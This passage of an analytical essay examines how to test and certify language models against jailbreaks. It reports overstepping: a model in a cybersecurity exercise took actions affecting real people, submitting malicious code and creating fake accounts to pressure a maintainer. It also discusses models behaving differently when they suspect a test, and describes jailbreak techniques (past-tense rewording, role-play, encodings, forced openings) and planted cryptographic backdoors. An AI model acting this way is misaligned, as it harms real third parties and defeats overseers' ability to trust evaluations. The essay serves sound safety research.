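The most serious objection to certificates for text is that no measure of distance between texts captures whether they mean the same thing. SmoothLLM's certificate and the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues both count changed characters. A radius large enough to include paraphrases would also include a vast number of texts with different meanings, some of which should get a different response. Images have the same problem, as the altered horses show, but it is less severe because most small changes to pixels leave the content unchanged.

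One reasonable reply is that certificates against edits are useful even though they don't cover rewordings. Optimized strings of characters are a real type of attack, and software can produce them in large numbers. A defense that reliably stopped them would force attackers to use readable text, which is easier for a filter or a person to interpret.

A better reply replaces the distance with a set of transformations. Robey and colleagues suggested paraphrasing prompts, and *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) developed such a defense. It applies transformations meant to preserve meaning, using a trained component to choose among them, and combines the results. In tests on three language models and three attacks, it balanced resistance and ordinary usefulness better than the other defenses tested. Like the scores for adversarial training,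 these results are experimental evidence and not a proof.

A proof based on the overlap argument could use a program that turns any prompt into a random paraphrase, and a system that votes over the model's responses to many of these paraphrases. If 99 percent of one prompt's paraphrases get a refusal, and a second prompt's paraphrases overlap with them by 80 percent, then at least 79 percent of the second prompt's paraphrases must also get a refusal. This holds for any language model and requires no measure of distance between texts. Two wordings count as close if the program turns them into mostly the same paraphrases, which is nearer to sameness of meaning than any count of edits.

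The overlap is hard to establish. A request has so many possible paraphrases that two samples may have none in common, even when the underlying distributions are nearly the same. The paraphrasing program would also probably be a language model, so an attacker could look for a wording that it paraphrases badly. The proof would then depend on the paraphraser's regularity, which somebody would also have to test or certify.

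## Whether a jailbreak counts as a nearby input

Holders of the five views disagree about jailbreaks partly because they measure nearness differently. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in a test, but later answers one of them when a user presents it as a scene in a play. If the new prompt is far from every tested prompt, the test didn't cover prompts of that kind, and the tester should add some. If the new prompt is near a tested one, the failure is evidence against pointwise smoothness, and any prompt the tester adds may have a similar failure near it.

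### Five measures and one pair of questions

Pixel distance, the usual measure of how close two images are, does not apply to text, such as the harmless questions "How do I bake bread?" and "How did people bake bread?" Even for images, it is a poor guide to what people see. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) shows pictures that are all equally far from one photograph by this measure, though some look far more different from it than others.

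For text, the closest equivalent is the number of character edits. Turning the first question, which has 20 characters, into the second takes eight edits. Turning it into "How do I fake blood?" takes four, so by this measure the question about baking is closer to one about stage makeup than to one about the history of bread.

Embedding distance compares lists of numbers that a model computes from texts. Texts about similar things get similar lists. The two bread questions are both about baking, so they would probably be close, although the result depends on which model computes the lists.

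The questions differ in meaning, since "In clay ovens" is a fair answer to the second but useless as an answer to the first. They may still make the same underlying request, because someone who wants to bake could use a detailed answer to either one. Whether they do depends on what the person wants, which the text may not reveal. A French translation of the first question would have the same meaning and underlying request but share hardly any of its characters.

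Whether two requests share a topic is a poor guide to whether a model should treat them alike. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) took 265 requests that could draw refusals and rewrote each to ask for something harmless on the same topic. Models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. In these cases, refusal depended on what the user asked for rather than on the topic, as it should.

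### Where known jailbreaks fall

The table compares five kinds of jailbreak with the plain request behind them.

| Kind of change | Characters | Meaning | Underlying request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the spelling | Some changed | Same | Same |
| Change of tense | Some changed | Somewhat different | Usually the same |
| Translation | Nearly all changed | Same | Same |
| Role-play | Many added | Different | Same |
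| Long conversation | Very many added | Different | Same by the end |

Noisy spelling is close to the plain request by every measure in the table, so it is the cleanest test of smoothness. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) sent 32 harmful prompts to GPT-4, which answered 3 percent of them as written. It answered 9 percent when lookalike numbers replaced some of the letters, and 16 percent when the vowels were removed. A single noisy version rarely succeeds, but the research on repeated attempts found that software that keeps trying new ones eventually gets answers to most requests. This is good evidence against pointwise smoothness but little evidence against rate stability, because the success rate for a single try changes only a little.

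A change of tense had a much larger effect. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, in up to 20 ways each. GPT-4o answered 1 percent of the original requests, 57 percent with one rewording per request, and 88 percent with 20. With 20 rewordings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0 to 53 percent and Llama-3 8B from 0 to 27 percent. Under a different judge model, the three rates with 20 rewordings were 65, 25 and 9 percent, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it was large for GPT-4o under every judge.

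The rewriting often also turned commands into questions, which may explain part of the effect, since Klerings and colleagues found that grammatical form alone can change refusal rates. But tense still mattered. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the future tense instead, the success rate was lower for all eight models in their main comparison, and only 5 percent for Claude.

*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the past-tense attack on 11 models from 2024 and 2025, using another set of 100 requests. The attack succeeded 57 percent of the time on average, with rates of 45 percent for GPT-5 and 61 percent for OpenAI's o3. The paper's judge counted an answer as a success if it contained any information that someone could plausibly misuse, so these rates may overstate how much practical help the answers gave.

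If inputs are near each other when they make the same underlying request, the past-tense result is evidence against the assumption that models behave alike on similar inputs. It is also evidence against assuming that a refusal rate measured in one tense holds in another, since the whole rate changed. Someone who measures nearness by meaning can reply that a question about history is a different question, and that the test left such questions out. This reply has some merit, because models should answer many questions about the history of crime and weapons. Their behavior therefore has to change somewhere between a harmful request and a legitimate historical question, and a past-tense rewording may lie close to that point. But on either view of nearness, a tester who had sent only plain requests would have had no warning of the failure.

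Translating a request changes far more characters than changing its tense, but often has less effect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite research in which safety training carried over to other languages, and in the study by Zhou and colleagues, Chinese versions significantly raised the harmful response rate of only one model in five. Measuring distance by character edits therefore ranks these two changes in the wrong order. Safety training sometimes fails on translated requests, and because translation keeps the meaning the same, these failures are evidence against the assumption that models behave alike on inputs with similar meanings.

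Role-play usually adds a lot of text to a request. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) tested four models on two sets of harmful requests. Depending on the model and the set, the models refused between 41.0 and 99.4 percent of requests without role-play and between 0 and 10.4 percent with it. But *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found refusal highly stable across role-play system prompts that gave a model an ordinary setting, such as a homework program for children. Role-play jailbreaks are best treated as a gap in test coverage, since few testers would claim that a test of plain requests covers them. They do refute the stronger assumption that a model's behavior depends only on the underlying request.

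Long conversations are the hardest to classify, because the input to the model includes everything said so far. The last message may closely resemble a tested prompt even when the conversation as a whole resembles nothing in the test. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19 percent of the time with a single message and 11.16 percent over several turns. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74 and 24.68 percent. But a conversation also gives the attacker more chances. If each attempt were independent and had the single-message chance of success, about five attempts would produce the higher rate for Claude and about ten would for GPT-5.4, so the increase may have little to do with how much the conversations differ from tested prompts.

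Measuring distance inside the model can give yet another answer. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) scored how unusual each prompt's internal representation was. The median score was 2.7 for both harmless and plainly harmful prompts, but 7.1 for one type of jailbreak. By this measure, these jailbreaks are outliers even when the request inside them is familiar.

### Safety training that covers too little

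Wei and colleagues offer an explanation in which most jailbreaks result from gaps in what safety training covers. Developers first train a model on an enormous and varied body of text, from which it learns to follow instructions in many forms. Later safety training uses a much narrower set of examples. The model can therefore handle some prompts that nothing in its training taught it to refuse, and it answers them. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization.

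Wei and colleagues' best evidence comes from prompts written in a standard computer encoding, which looks like gibberish to a person. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read it, and 91 percent of its replies were unclear or off topic. GPT-4, a more capable model, could read it and gave on-topic answers to 34 percent of the harmful prompts. The weakness appeared only once the model could read the encoding, an ability that safety training had not covered. Wei and colleagues conclude that making models larger will not solve the problem by itself, because safety training must cover each new ability.

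They describe a second cause, competing objectives. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but also to follow instructions and continue text plausibly, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22 percent of the prompts when an attack told it to begin its reply with a cheerful, agreeable opening, and to 6 percent when the required opening was a neutral greeting. Safety training on more kinds of requests would not necessarily help, since the model may fail on a familiar kind when another goal outweighs refusal.

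Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for both causes was indirect, because they could not see how the companies had trained their models. The 34 percent figure also represents only 11 answers out of 32 prompts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion later tested coverage more directly. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo extra training on refusals of past-tense questions based on 50 harmful requests, then tested it on 50 others. When these refusals made up 2 percent of the extra training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74 to 24 percent. At 5 percent of the data it fell to zero, but the model then refused 22 percent of borderline harmless requests, up from 3 percent. A few hundred examples were enough to extend refusal to new past-tense requests, which suggests that such requests had been missing from the original training.

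Extra training of this kind may have little effect on prompts that differ much from the examples. Wei and colleagues mention evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. All the role-play attacks failed on it, and it even refused a harmless request presented in the same way. But at least one of the other attacks worked for each of the 32 harmful prompts.

On this account, testers should measure an input's distance from the safety training data instead of from prompts the model has refused in tests. A prompt can be close to one of those and still be outside what the training covered. Developers could measure this distance, but outsiders rarely see the data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition to attack AI agents and gives a hint that this distance matters. Attacks succeeded less often in coding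 scenarios, possibly because these looked more like the models' safety training data.

### Harm that a model represents but does not act on

According to a rival account, safety training may teach a model to recognize harm in a wide range of inputs, but a jailbroken model fails to refuse what it recognizes as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the basic evidence in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They found a direction for harmfulness that was separate from the refusal direction Arditi and colleagues had identified. Pushing a model's internal activity along the harmfulness direction could make the model treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgment of harm.

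If a model can recognize harm without refusing, a jailbreak could suppress refusal and leave that recognition intact. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a clear case in a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model. After the attack had broken refusal, a monitor that read the model's harm signal still caught every harmful prompt and raised no false alarms. Using that signal to restore refusal was much harder. The best attempts to strengthen it restored refusal for 71 to 83 percent of harmful prompts, but also made the model refuse 40 to 50 percent of harmless ones.

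Other jailbreaks do seem to hide the harm. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks significantly weakened the harm signal in most of the models it tested. But the kinds of jailbreak that weakened it most were not the most successful, so this can't fully explain why they work.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found both mechanisms in the same models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They measured the harm and refusal signals at the end of the prompt. An attack that assigned the model a persona left the harm signal in place but suppressed the refusal signal. An attack that disguised requests as computer code suppressed both. An attack that reworded requests persuasively suppressed the harm signal but activated the refusal signal, and still succeeded, which neither account predicts in its simple form. Once the model began its answer, the harm signal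 returned strongly for the persona and rewording attacks and more weakly for the code attack. Training that tied the two signals together in both the prompt and the answer cut the average attack success rate to less than a quarter of what it had been.

The experiments by Xu and colleagues allow a similar comparison without looking inside the models. They used a second copy of each model as a filter, asking it to rate how likely a request was to be seeking harmful output. Requests disguised as code succeeded 61 percent of the time without the filter, but only 2 percent got past it. The models evidently detected something wrong with these prompts when asked to check, yet answered most of them when no check was requested. Past-tense questions succeeded about as often without the filter, and 75 percent of them passed it. GPT-5, for example, wrote that one such question suggested an academic interest.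 This fits the idea that a change of tense hides the harm while a code disguise mostly bypasses refusal. However, the filter may have reacted to the odd format of the code prompts rather than their content, and Xu and colleagues did not measure how many harmless requests it would block.

If a model represents the harm in a jailbreak, the jailbreak is close to the plain request in the feature that should decide the answer, and failing to treat the two alike is irregular behavior. If the model does not represent the harm, the two prompts are far apart in its representation, and the failure is a gap in what it learned. The evidence supports the first description for some attacks and the second for others, so jailbreaks as a group don't count for or against feature-space regularity.

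### Attackers who need not stay close

Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether nearness should matter in security. More than fifty papers on defenses for image classifiers had used roughly the same rules, under which the attacker gets a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where attackers would have to keep their changes too small to notice, and found no convincing example. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright detector, because their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues therefore described the usual research problem as an abstract game with no connection to a specific security concern.

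They also showed that a defense can resist small changes to an image and still fail against other kinds of change. One defense for a classifier of handwritten digits had resisted every attempt to break it with small changes to the pixels. It failed on every image when an attacker could alter the background freely while leaving the digit readable. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled it, after a median of six tries.

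This criticism applies even more strongly to jailbreaks. A person who wants harmful information can send any text that produces it, and gains nothing by staying close to a prompt in a test set. A jailbreak's closeness to tested prompts is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is, but it matters to testers, who need to know which untested prompts their results cover.

Small changes had a practical purpose in the original research. Gilmer and colleagues, who included Goodfellow, explain that Goodfellow and his earlier coauthors had meant them as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. If a change is small enough, the correct label stays the same, so a researcher can grade the answer without asking anyone what the new image shows. Small character edits to text don't guarantee that the correct response stays the same, as the bread and fake blood examples show. Keeping the underlying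 request the same is more reliable, because a model that should refuse a request in one form should usually refuse it in another.

### Robust to which changes

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, offer a way to state such claims without choosing a single measure of nearness. They argue that nothing is simply robust. A claim of robustness has to name the thing that should stay stable (the target), the thing that varies (the modifier), the range of variation (the domain) and the amount of change in the target that is acceptable (the tolerance). The target *T* is robust if, for every change *m* in the domain,

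*d*(*T*, *T*ₘ) ≤ *α*

where *T*ₘ is the target after the change, *d* measures the difference and *α* is the tolerance.

Suppose the target is the share of harmful requests that GPT-4o answers, the modifier is the wording, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. GPT-4o was robust to the paraphrases that Zhou and colleagues tried, which changed this share by less than 5 points, but not to a change to the past tense, which changed it by far more. The two results do not conflict, and neither shows whether GPT-4o is robust in general.

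Much of the dispute about jailbreaks is over which changes to an input belong in the domain. People who call a past-tense question a nearby input include changes of tense, while people who call it a gap in coverage leave them out. A tester who states the domain in advance avoids this dispute. But the definition doesn't specify which domain to choose, and it doesn't cover changes that nobody thought to list. For those, a tester still needs a measure of distance that predicts the model's behavior.

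### Measuring failure against distance

Experiments could test whether such a measure exists. A researcher could take 100 harmful requests and alter each in the five ways listed in the table, in four steps from slight to extreme. Collecting ten answers to each version would produce 20,000 answers, which a small team could easily manage. People would need to check that each version was still a request for the same thing. The researcher would also need to alter harmless requests in the same ways, to see whether the model was merely reacting to odd text. The researcher could then plot the failure rate against distance in character edits, in embeddings, in human ratings of meaning and in the model's own representations. The worst version at each distance would need to be plotted separately, because the average failure rate can stay low even if the model fails every time on a few versions.

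If failures rose gradually with distance under one of these measures, a tester could state how far from the tested inputs a result holds. The worst-case view would be right even about clearly close inputs if some versions failed at the smallest distances under every measure. A harder test would be to predict the failure rate for one kind of change, such as tense, using only the results for the others.

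Existing results suggest that no single curve will fit every model. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 45 percent of past-tense questions but only 3 percent of requests in a cipher, which changes far more of the text. The order was reversed for DeepSeek-V3, at 35 percent for the past tense and 89 percent for the cipher. Differences in safety training could explain this. If they do, developers would have to draw the curves, measuring distance from their own training data. If even that distance failed to predict results for the kind of change left out, testers would have to try each kind directly.

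## Who or what chooses the inputs

How much a rare failure matters depends on who or what chooses the prompts, even if testers agree on which prompts are similar. Ordinary users send whatever they need answered, so the model's average behavior on their prompts matters most, but an attacker looks for the worst prompt, so the model's worst behavior matters. A model that recognizes tests and behaves better in them also makes a kind of choice, because it determines whether its failures appear in the test or only in real use.

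### One failure region, three selectors

Suppose a model gives harmful help only when a prompt has one particular combination of 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it uses the past tense or mentions a profession. If every combination is equally common in ordinary users' prompts, one prompt in 2^20, or about one in a million, will get harmful help.

For ordinary use, this region is almost negligible. There is about a 0.1 percent chance that any of a thousand prompts falls in it, and a service that receives ten million prompts a day would have about ten failures daily. That would be too many only if a single failure could do great damage.

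One failing prompt is enough for an attacker, who can send it again and share it. The failure rate among the attacker's prompts then rises from one in a million to 100 percent. Finding such a prompt by random guessing would take about a million attempts on average. But if the model's refusals weaken slightly with each correct feature, the attacker can change one feature at a time, keep the changes that help, and find a failing prompt within 21 attempts.

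Now suppose that one of the 20 features is a trace of real use, such as a long history of unrelated conversations, and that no test prompt has it. The tester then can't find the region, however many prompts the test contains. If refusals weaken only when the trace is present, a guided search won't help either, because none of the tester's prompts will show any weakening. Users and attackers can find the region as easily as before, since their prompts can have the trace.

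| Who chooses the prompts | Prompts sent | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Ordinary users | 10 million | Over 99.9% |
| Attacker guessing at random | 21 | 0.002% |
| Attacker following hints | 21 | 100% |
| Tester whose prompts lack the trace | Any number | 0% |

People who hold the statistical view and those who hold the worst-case view could agree on every number in this table, but they disagree about which row a safety claim should describe. A public chatbot has both ordinary users and attackers, so its developer needs to know both kinds of risk.

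### Why a guided search finds what sampling misses

The number of random prompts needed to find a failure depends only on the size of the failure region. If the model in the example depended on 40 features instead of 20, the region would be a million times smaller, and random guessing would take about a trillion attempts, while a guided search would take at most 41. Making failures rarer therefore protects ordinary users much more than it slows an attacker who gets hints.

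Without hints, the attacker in the original example would have to try combinations one by one, about half a million on average. Real models lie somewhere between these cases, and the attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues got useful hints from partial successes.

The effort a search takes is a better measure of this risk than the size of the region. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, timed how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The experts still found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

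### What a failed search is worth

If a skilled team searches for a failure and finds none, the result may be strong evidence of safety or no evidence at all. Kaur shows that this depends on two probabilities. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the search succeeds on a model with the flaw, and *q*₀ the chance that it reports a success on an acceptable model, for example because the judge mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one. After *n* independent searches have failed,

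new odds of a flaw = old odds · [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]^*n*

Suppose the tester initially puts the probability of a flaw at 50 percent. If *q*₁ is 90 percent and *q*₀ is 10 percent, one failed search lowers that probability to 10 percent. If *q*₀ is instead 85 percent, the probability falls only to 40 percent, and if *q*₀ is also 90 percent, it stays at 50. An attack success rate is at best an estimate of *q*₁, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

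A search that separates flawed models from acceptable ones can replace a very large benchmark. Kaur considers a search that finds a failure in 90 percent of flawed models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. When this search finds nothing, Kaur calculates, the result is as strong evidence as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure, if a flawed model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one half as often. For a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, three searches that find nothing would justify release. With a benchmark, the regulator would need 915 prompts without a failure if a flawed model fails once in 100 prompts, and about 92,000 if it fails once in 10,000.

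To estimate *q*₁, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the flaw. They run the same search on it and measure how often the search succeeds. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate. Without that rate, a reader cannot tell whether a search found nothing because the model is safe or because the search was poor.

The number of searches can also be misleading. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one search, because the attempts are not independent. Kaur counts a second search only if it starts over with a different operator or random seed and uses no information from the first.

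Even that may not be enough if both teams use the same methods. Suppose a method always finds nine tenths of possible flaws and can never find the rest. For a single search, *q*₁ is still 90 percent. But if three searches fail and *q*₀ is 10 percent, the probability of a flaw is about 12 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if the searches were independent. After the first failure, the tester learns nothing more about the unreachable flaws by repeating the method. The positive control has the same weakness, since a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose in training. And if the real model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the success rate on the control will overstate the chance of finding a real flaw.

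### A sharp change at the edge of the test

If a model behaves differently when it is being tested, its behavior can change sharply between similar inputs, as it does with adversarial examples, but here the change falls exactly on the boundary between tested and untested inputs. For example, two prompts can make the same request and differ only in a detail that suggests a test, such as an obviously invented company name. If the model refuses one and answers the other, pointwise smoothness fails between them.

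A tester has some chance of finding most failures of this type, because some test prompts fall on each side of the change. In this case, all the test prompts fall on the safe side. The refusal rate can stay the same across thousands of rewordings, and the highest elicitation probabilities can lie exactly on a straight line, but neither result is guaranteed to hold in real use.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, treats this as a problem of information. A model can vary its behavior between tests and real use only if something in the interaction gives the setting away. Let *R* be the setting and *Z* everything the model sees. The mutual information *I*(*Z*; *R*) measures how much *Z* reveals about *R*. It is zero if tests and real use look exactly alike, and about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if the two are equally common and always distinguishable. Because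 the model acts only on what it sees, its actions cannot reveal more about the setting than *Z* does. Santos-Grueiro uses this to derive the bound

|risk in tests − risk in real use| ≤ *B* · √(2 · *I*(*Z*; *R*))

where risk means average harm and *B* is the greatest harm that one action can do.

If the only clue to the setting is right 55 percent of the time, *I* is about 0.005 and the two risks can differ by at most 10 percent of *B*. If the clue is right 75 percent of the time, the limit is 51 percent of *B*. At around 95 percent, the limit reaches *B* itself. Small leaks of information about the setting are therefore tolerable, but the limit gives no guarantee for a test that is easy to recognize.

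The bound's square-root form requires tests and real use to be equally likely beforehand. The bound also requires the same action to be equally harmful in both settings. Santos-Grueiro's theorem allows the harm to differ, but then the bound can fail, because an attack that is harmless against a simulated company can be very harmful against a real one. The two risks would then differ even if the model could not tell which setting it was in and always acted the same way.

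Inputs can leak a lot about whether a model is being tested without the model using that information. For example, a test made up entirely of harmful requests is easy to distinguish from ordinary traffic, but a model may still treat each request the same way in both settings.

Nobody can calculate the mutual information for real conversations, so Santos-Grueiro used a stand-in. A small classifier predicted the context from a model's internal activity, and training penalized the model whenever the prediction was correct. In one experiment, the contexts were a conversation with a scientist and one with a believer in a flat Earth, and the failure was agreeing with the believer. This training could suppress the failures without measurably harming the model's usefulness, but the classifier's accuracy didn't reliably show when it had done so. With one model, accuracy fell to near chance while the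 model was still agreeing with the false claim. In another experiment, the model stopped writing insecure code in response to a hidden cue even though the classifier could still detect the cue. A tester therefore cannot conclude from a classifier's failure that a model no longer distinguishes between contexts. These were small demonstrations that measured each failure on a fixed prompt, and none used a real distinction between testing and deployment.

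### Suspecting a test and acting on the suspicion

Current models often recognize tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

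The 96 percent figure alone does not show how well Mythos 5.2 can distinguish tests from real use, which also depends on how often it has the same suspicion in real conversations. If that rate were also 96 percent, the suspicion would carry no information about whether a conversation was a test.

It also does not show that the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Let *s* be the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, *b*₁ its rate of bad behavior when it does, and *b*₀ its rate when it does not. If only the suspicion matters, the test will understate the rate of bad behavior in real use by

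(*s* in tests − *s* in real use) · (*b*₀ − *b*₁)

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96 percent of tests and 10 percent of real conversations, and behaves badly 0.1 percent of the time when suspicious and 5 percent when not. Its rate of bad behavior will be about 0.3 percent in tests and 4.5 percent in real conversations. If the model behaves the same whether or not it is suspicious, the two rates will be equal no matter how often it recognizes tests. AISI's figure is only one of the four numbers needed for this calculation.

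Anthropic's own measure comes closer to measuring behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company had an investigator with interpretability tools examine records of automated tests, which a judge then scored. A record counted if the model internally treated the situation as a test and this appeared to shape a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of the records counted, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The figure is probably lower than AISI's partly because a record did not count if the model only considered that it might be in a test. But the choice could have been trivial, and the score does not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

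凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's study, provides some evidence that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. Monitoring can occur in real use as well as in tests, so this is related to recognizing tests but not the same.

Suspicion does not always improve behavior. In July 2026, AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

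Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. If this belief made the attacks more likely, *b*₁ is higher than *b*₀ for this behavior, and a test could overstate the risk in real use. But the model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, so the belief may have been an excuse for the attacks rather than their cause. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. This seems right, since the targets in the original incident were real and the model's suspicion did not protect them.

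A record of good behavior is harder to interpret when the model may know it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better in this kind of test. Either better training or greater awareness of the test could explain the improvement.

Within one test, the tasks that make a model suspect it is being tested may also be the most tempting or the most obviously harmful, so comparing its behavior with and without suspicion would not show whether suspicion caused the difference. A better experiment would give the model the same tasks with and without clues that suggest a test, check that its suspicion changes, and compare its behavior. The check would have to include the model's internal activity, because a model can recognize a test without writing anything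 about it.

### Triggers that no efficient test can find

A dishonest developer could build a model that passes every test but contains a backdoor, a mechanism that changes the model's decision when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. If the company hides a backdoor in the program, it can sell applicants a small change to their application, perhaps in the last few digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

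The trigger can be a digital signature. A signature scheme has a secret key, which its owner uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check signatures. Without the secret key, no one can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed messages. The dishonest company adds a check to the program that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the program gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise, it works normally.

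Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor of this kind can be added to a model produced by any training procedure, and that no efficient black-box test can detect it. A black-box test sends inputs to the model and looks only at the outputs. It is efficient if the computation it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Every input can have a failing input close to it, but trying a wrong signature doesn't help find the right one, so a guided search does no better than guessing. If only one of 2^256 possible strings were valid, a random guess would succeed about once in 10^77 attempts.

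In Kaur's terms, such a model would be a positive control on which every efficient black-box search fails, so *q*₁ would be no higher than *q*₀. A failed search would then be no evidence against this type of flaw, even if the same search were very good at finding other types.

A tester who can read the program's code might notice the signature check, which this construction doesn't hide. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the trained network and its training data. To plant one, the dishonest company follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. But these constructions cover two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer, not language models.

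Developers can sometimes neutralize a backdoor without finding it. The guarantee from randomized smoothing holds for any network, so it covers planted triggers that change the input by less than the certified distance. A dishonest company that knows this distance can design a trigger that changes the input by more.

### The assumptions after the 2026 results in cryptography

The black-box theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them, but nobody has proved that they exist. The backdoors that remain undetectable under full inspection need stronger assumptions. One relies on the difficulty of finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The other relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden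 group of mutually connected points in a random network.

The theorem would still hold if some signature schemes turned out to be weak, because it works with essentially any secure scheme, and one-way functions exist as long as at least one candidate is sound. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have not published the details, but they say that the new standards meant to resist quantum computers do not share these weaknesses. Someone who knew of such a weakness in a backdoor's signature scheme might be able to forge a signature and reveal the trigger.

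Anthropic's other recent results include a new quantum attack on lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack applies to structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthened those systems' theoretical foundations. The backdoor for fully inspected networks relies on an assumption about arbitrary lattices, which the new attack does not affect.

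The panel also mentions attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. These attacks take slightly less than exponential time, which is still far more than the theorem allows for an efficient test. A dishonest developer might need longer keys, but the theorem would not change. None of these results concerns the planted clique problem. Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger.

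### Why ordinary training is different

The theorem shows that someone with a secret key can build an undetectable trigger, but not that ordinary training, in which nobody generates such a key, produces one. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone may be able to exploit a natural adversarial example, whereas using one of their backdoors requires a key that only the dishonest developer and chosen associates have.

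*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker cannot install a cryptographic trigger rule only by adding labeled examples to the training data, some with the trigger and some without. A cryptographic rule must be too hard to learn from examples. But if the trained model responds correctly to new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from the attacker's examples, and anyone with as many labeled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too.

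Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was simple, the attacker's success at installing the trigger and a defender's success at reconstructing it rose together, but both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard.

This argument is about deliberate attacks, but it also implies that ordinary training on examples is unlikely to produce a cryptographic trigger by accident. It doesn't rule out other ways of inserting a trigger, such as writing it directly into the weights or tampering with the random numbers used in training, which are the methods Goldwasser and colleagues use.

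Natural triggers are still not easy to find. Kaneko's defender has full access to the model and already has examples of inputs that contain the trigger, while a tester who has never seen a failure has no such examples. A model could learn to behave differently after a certain date, or whenever a prompt looks like a test. Both rules are simple enough to learn from examples, but a tester could miss them if every test prompt triggered the rule or none did.

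## Whether newer models behave more regularly

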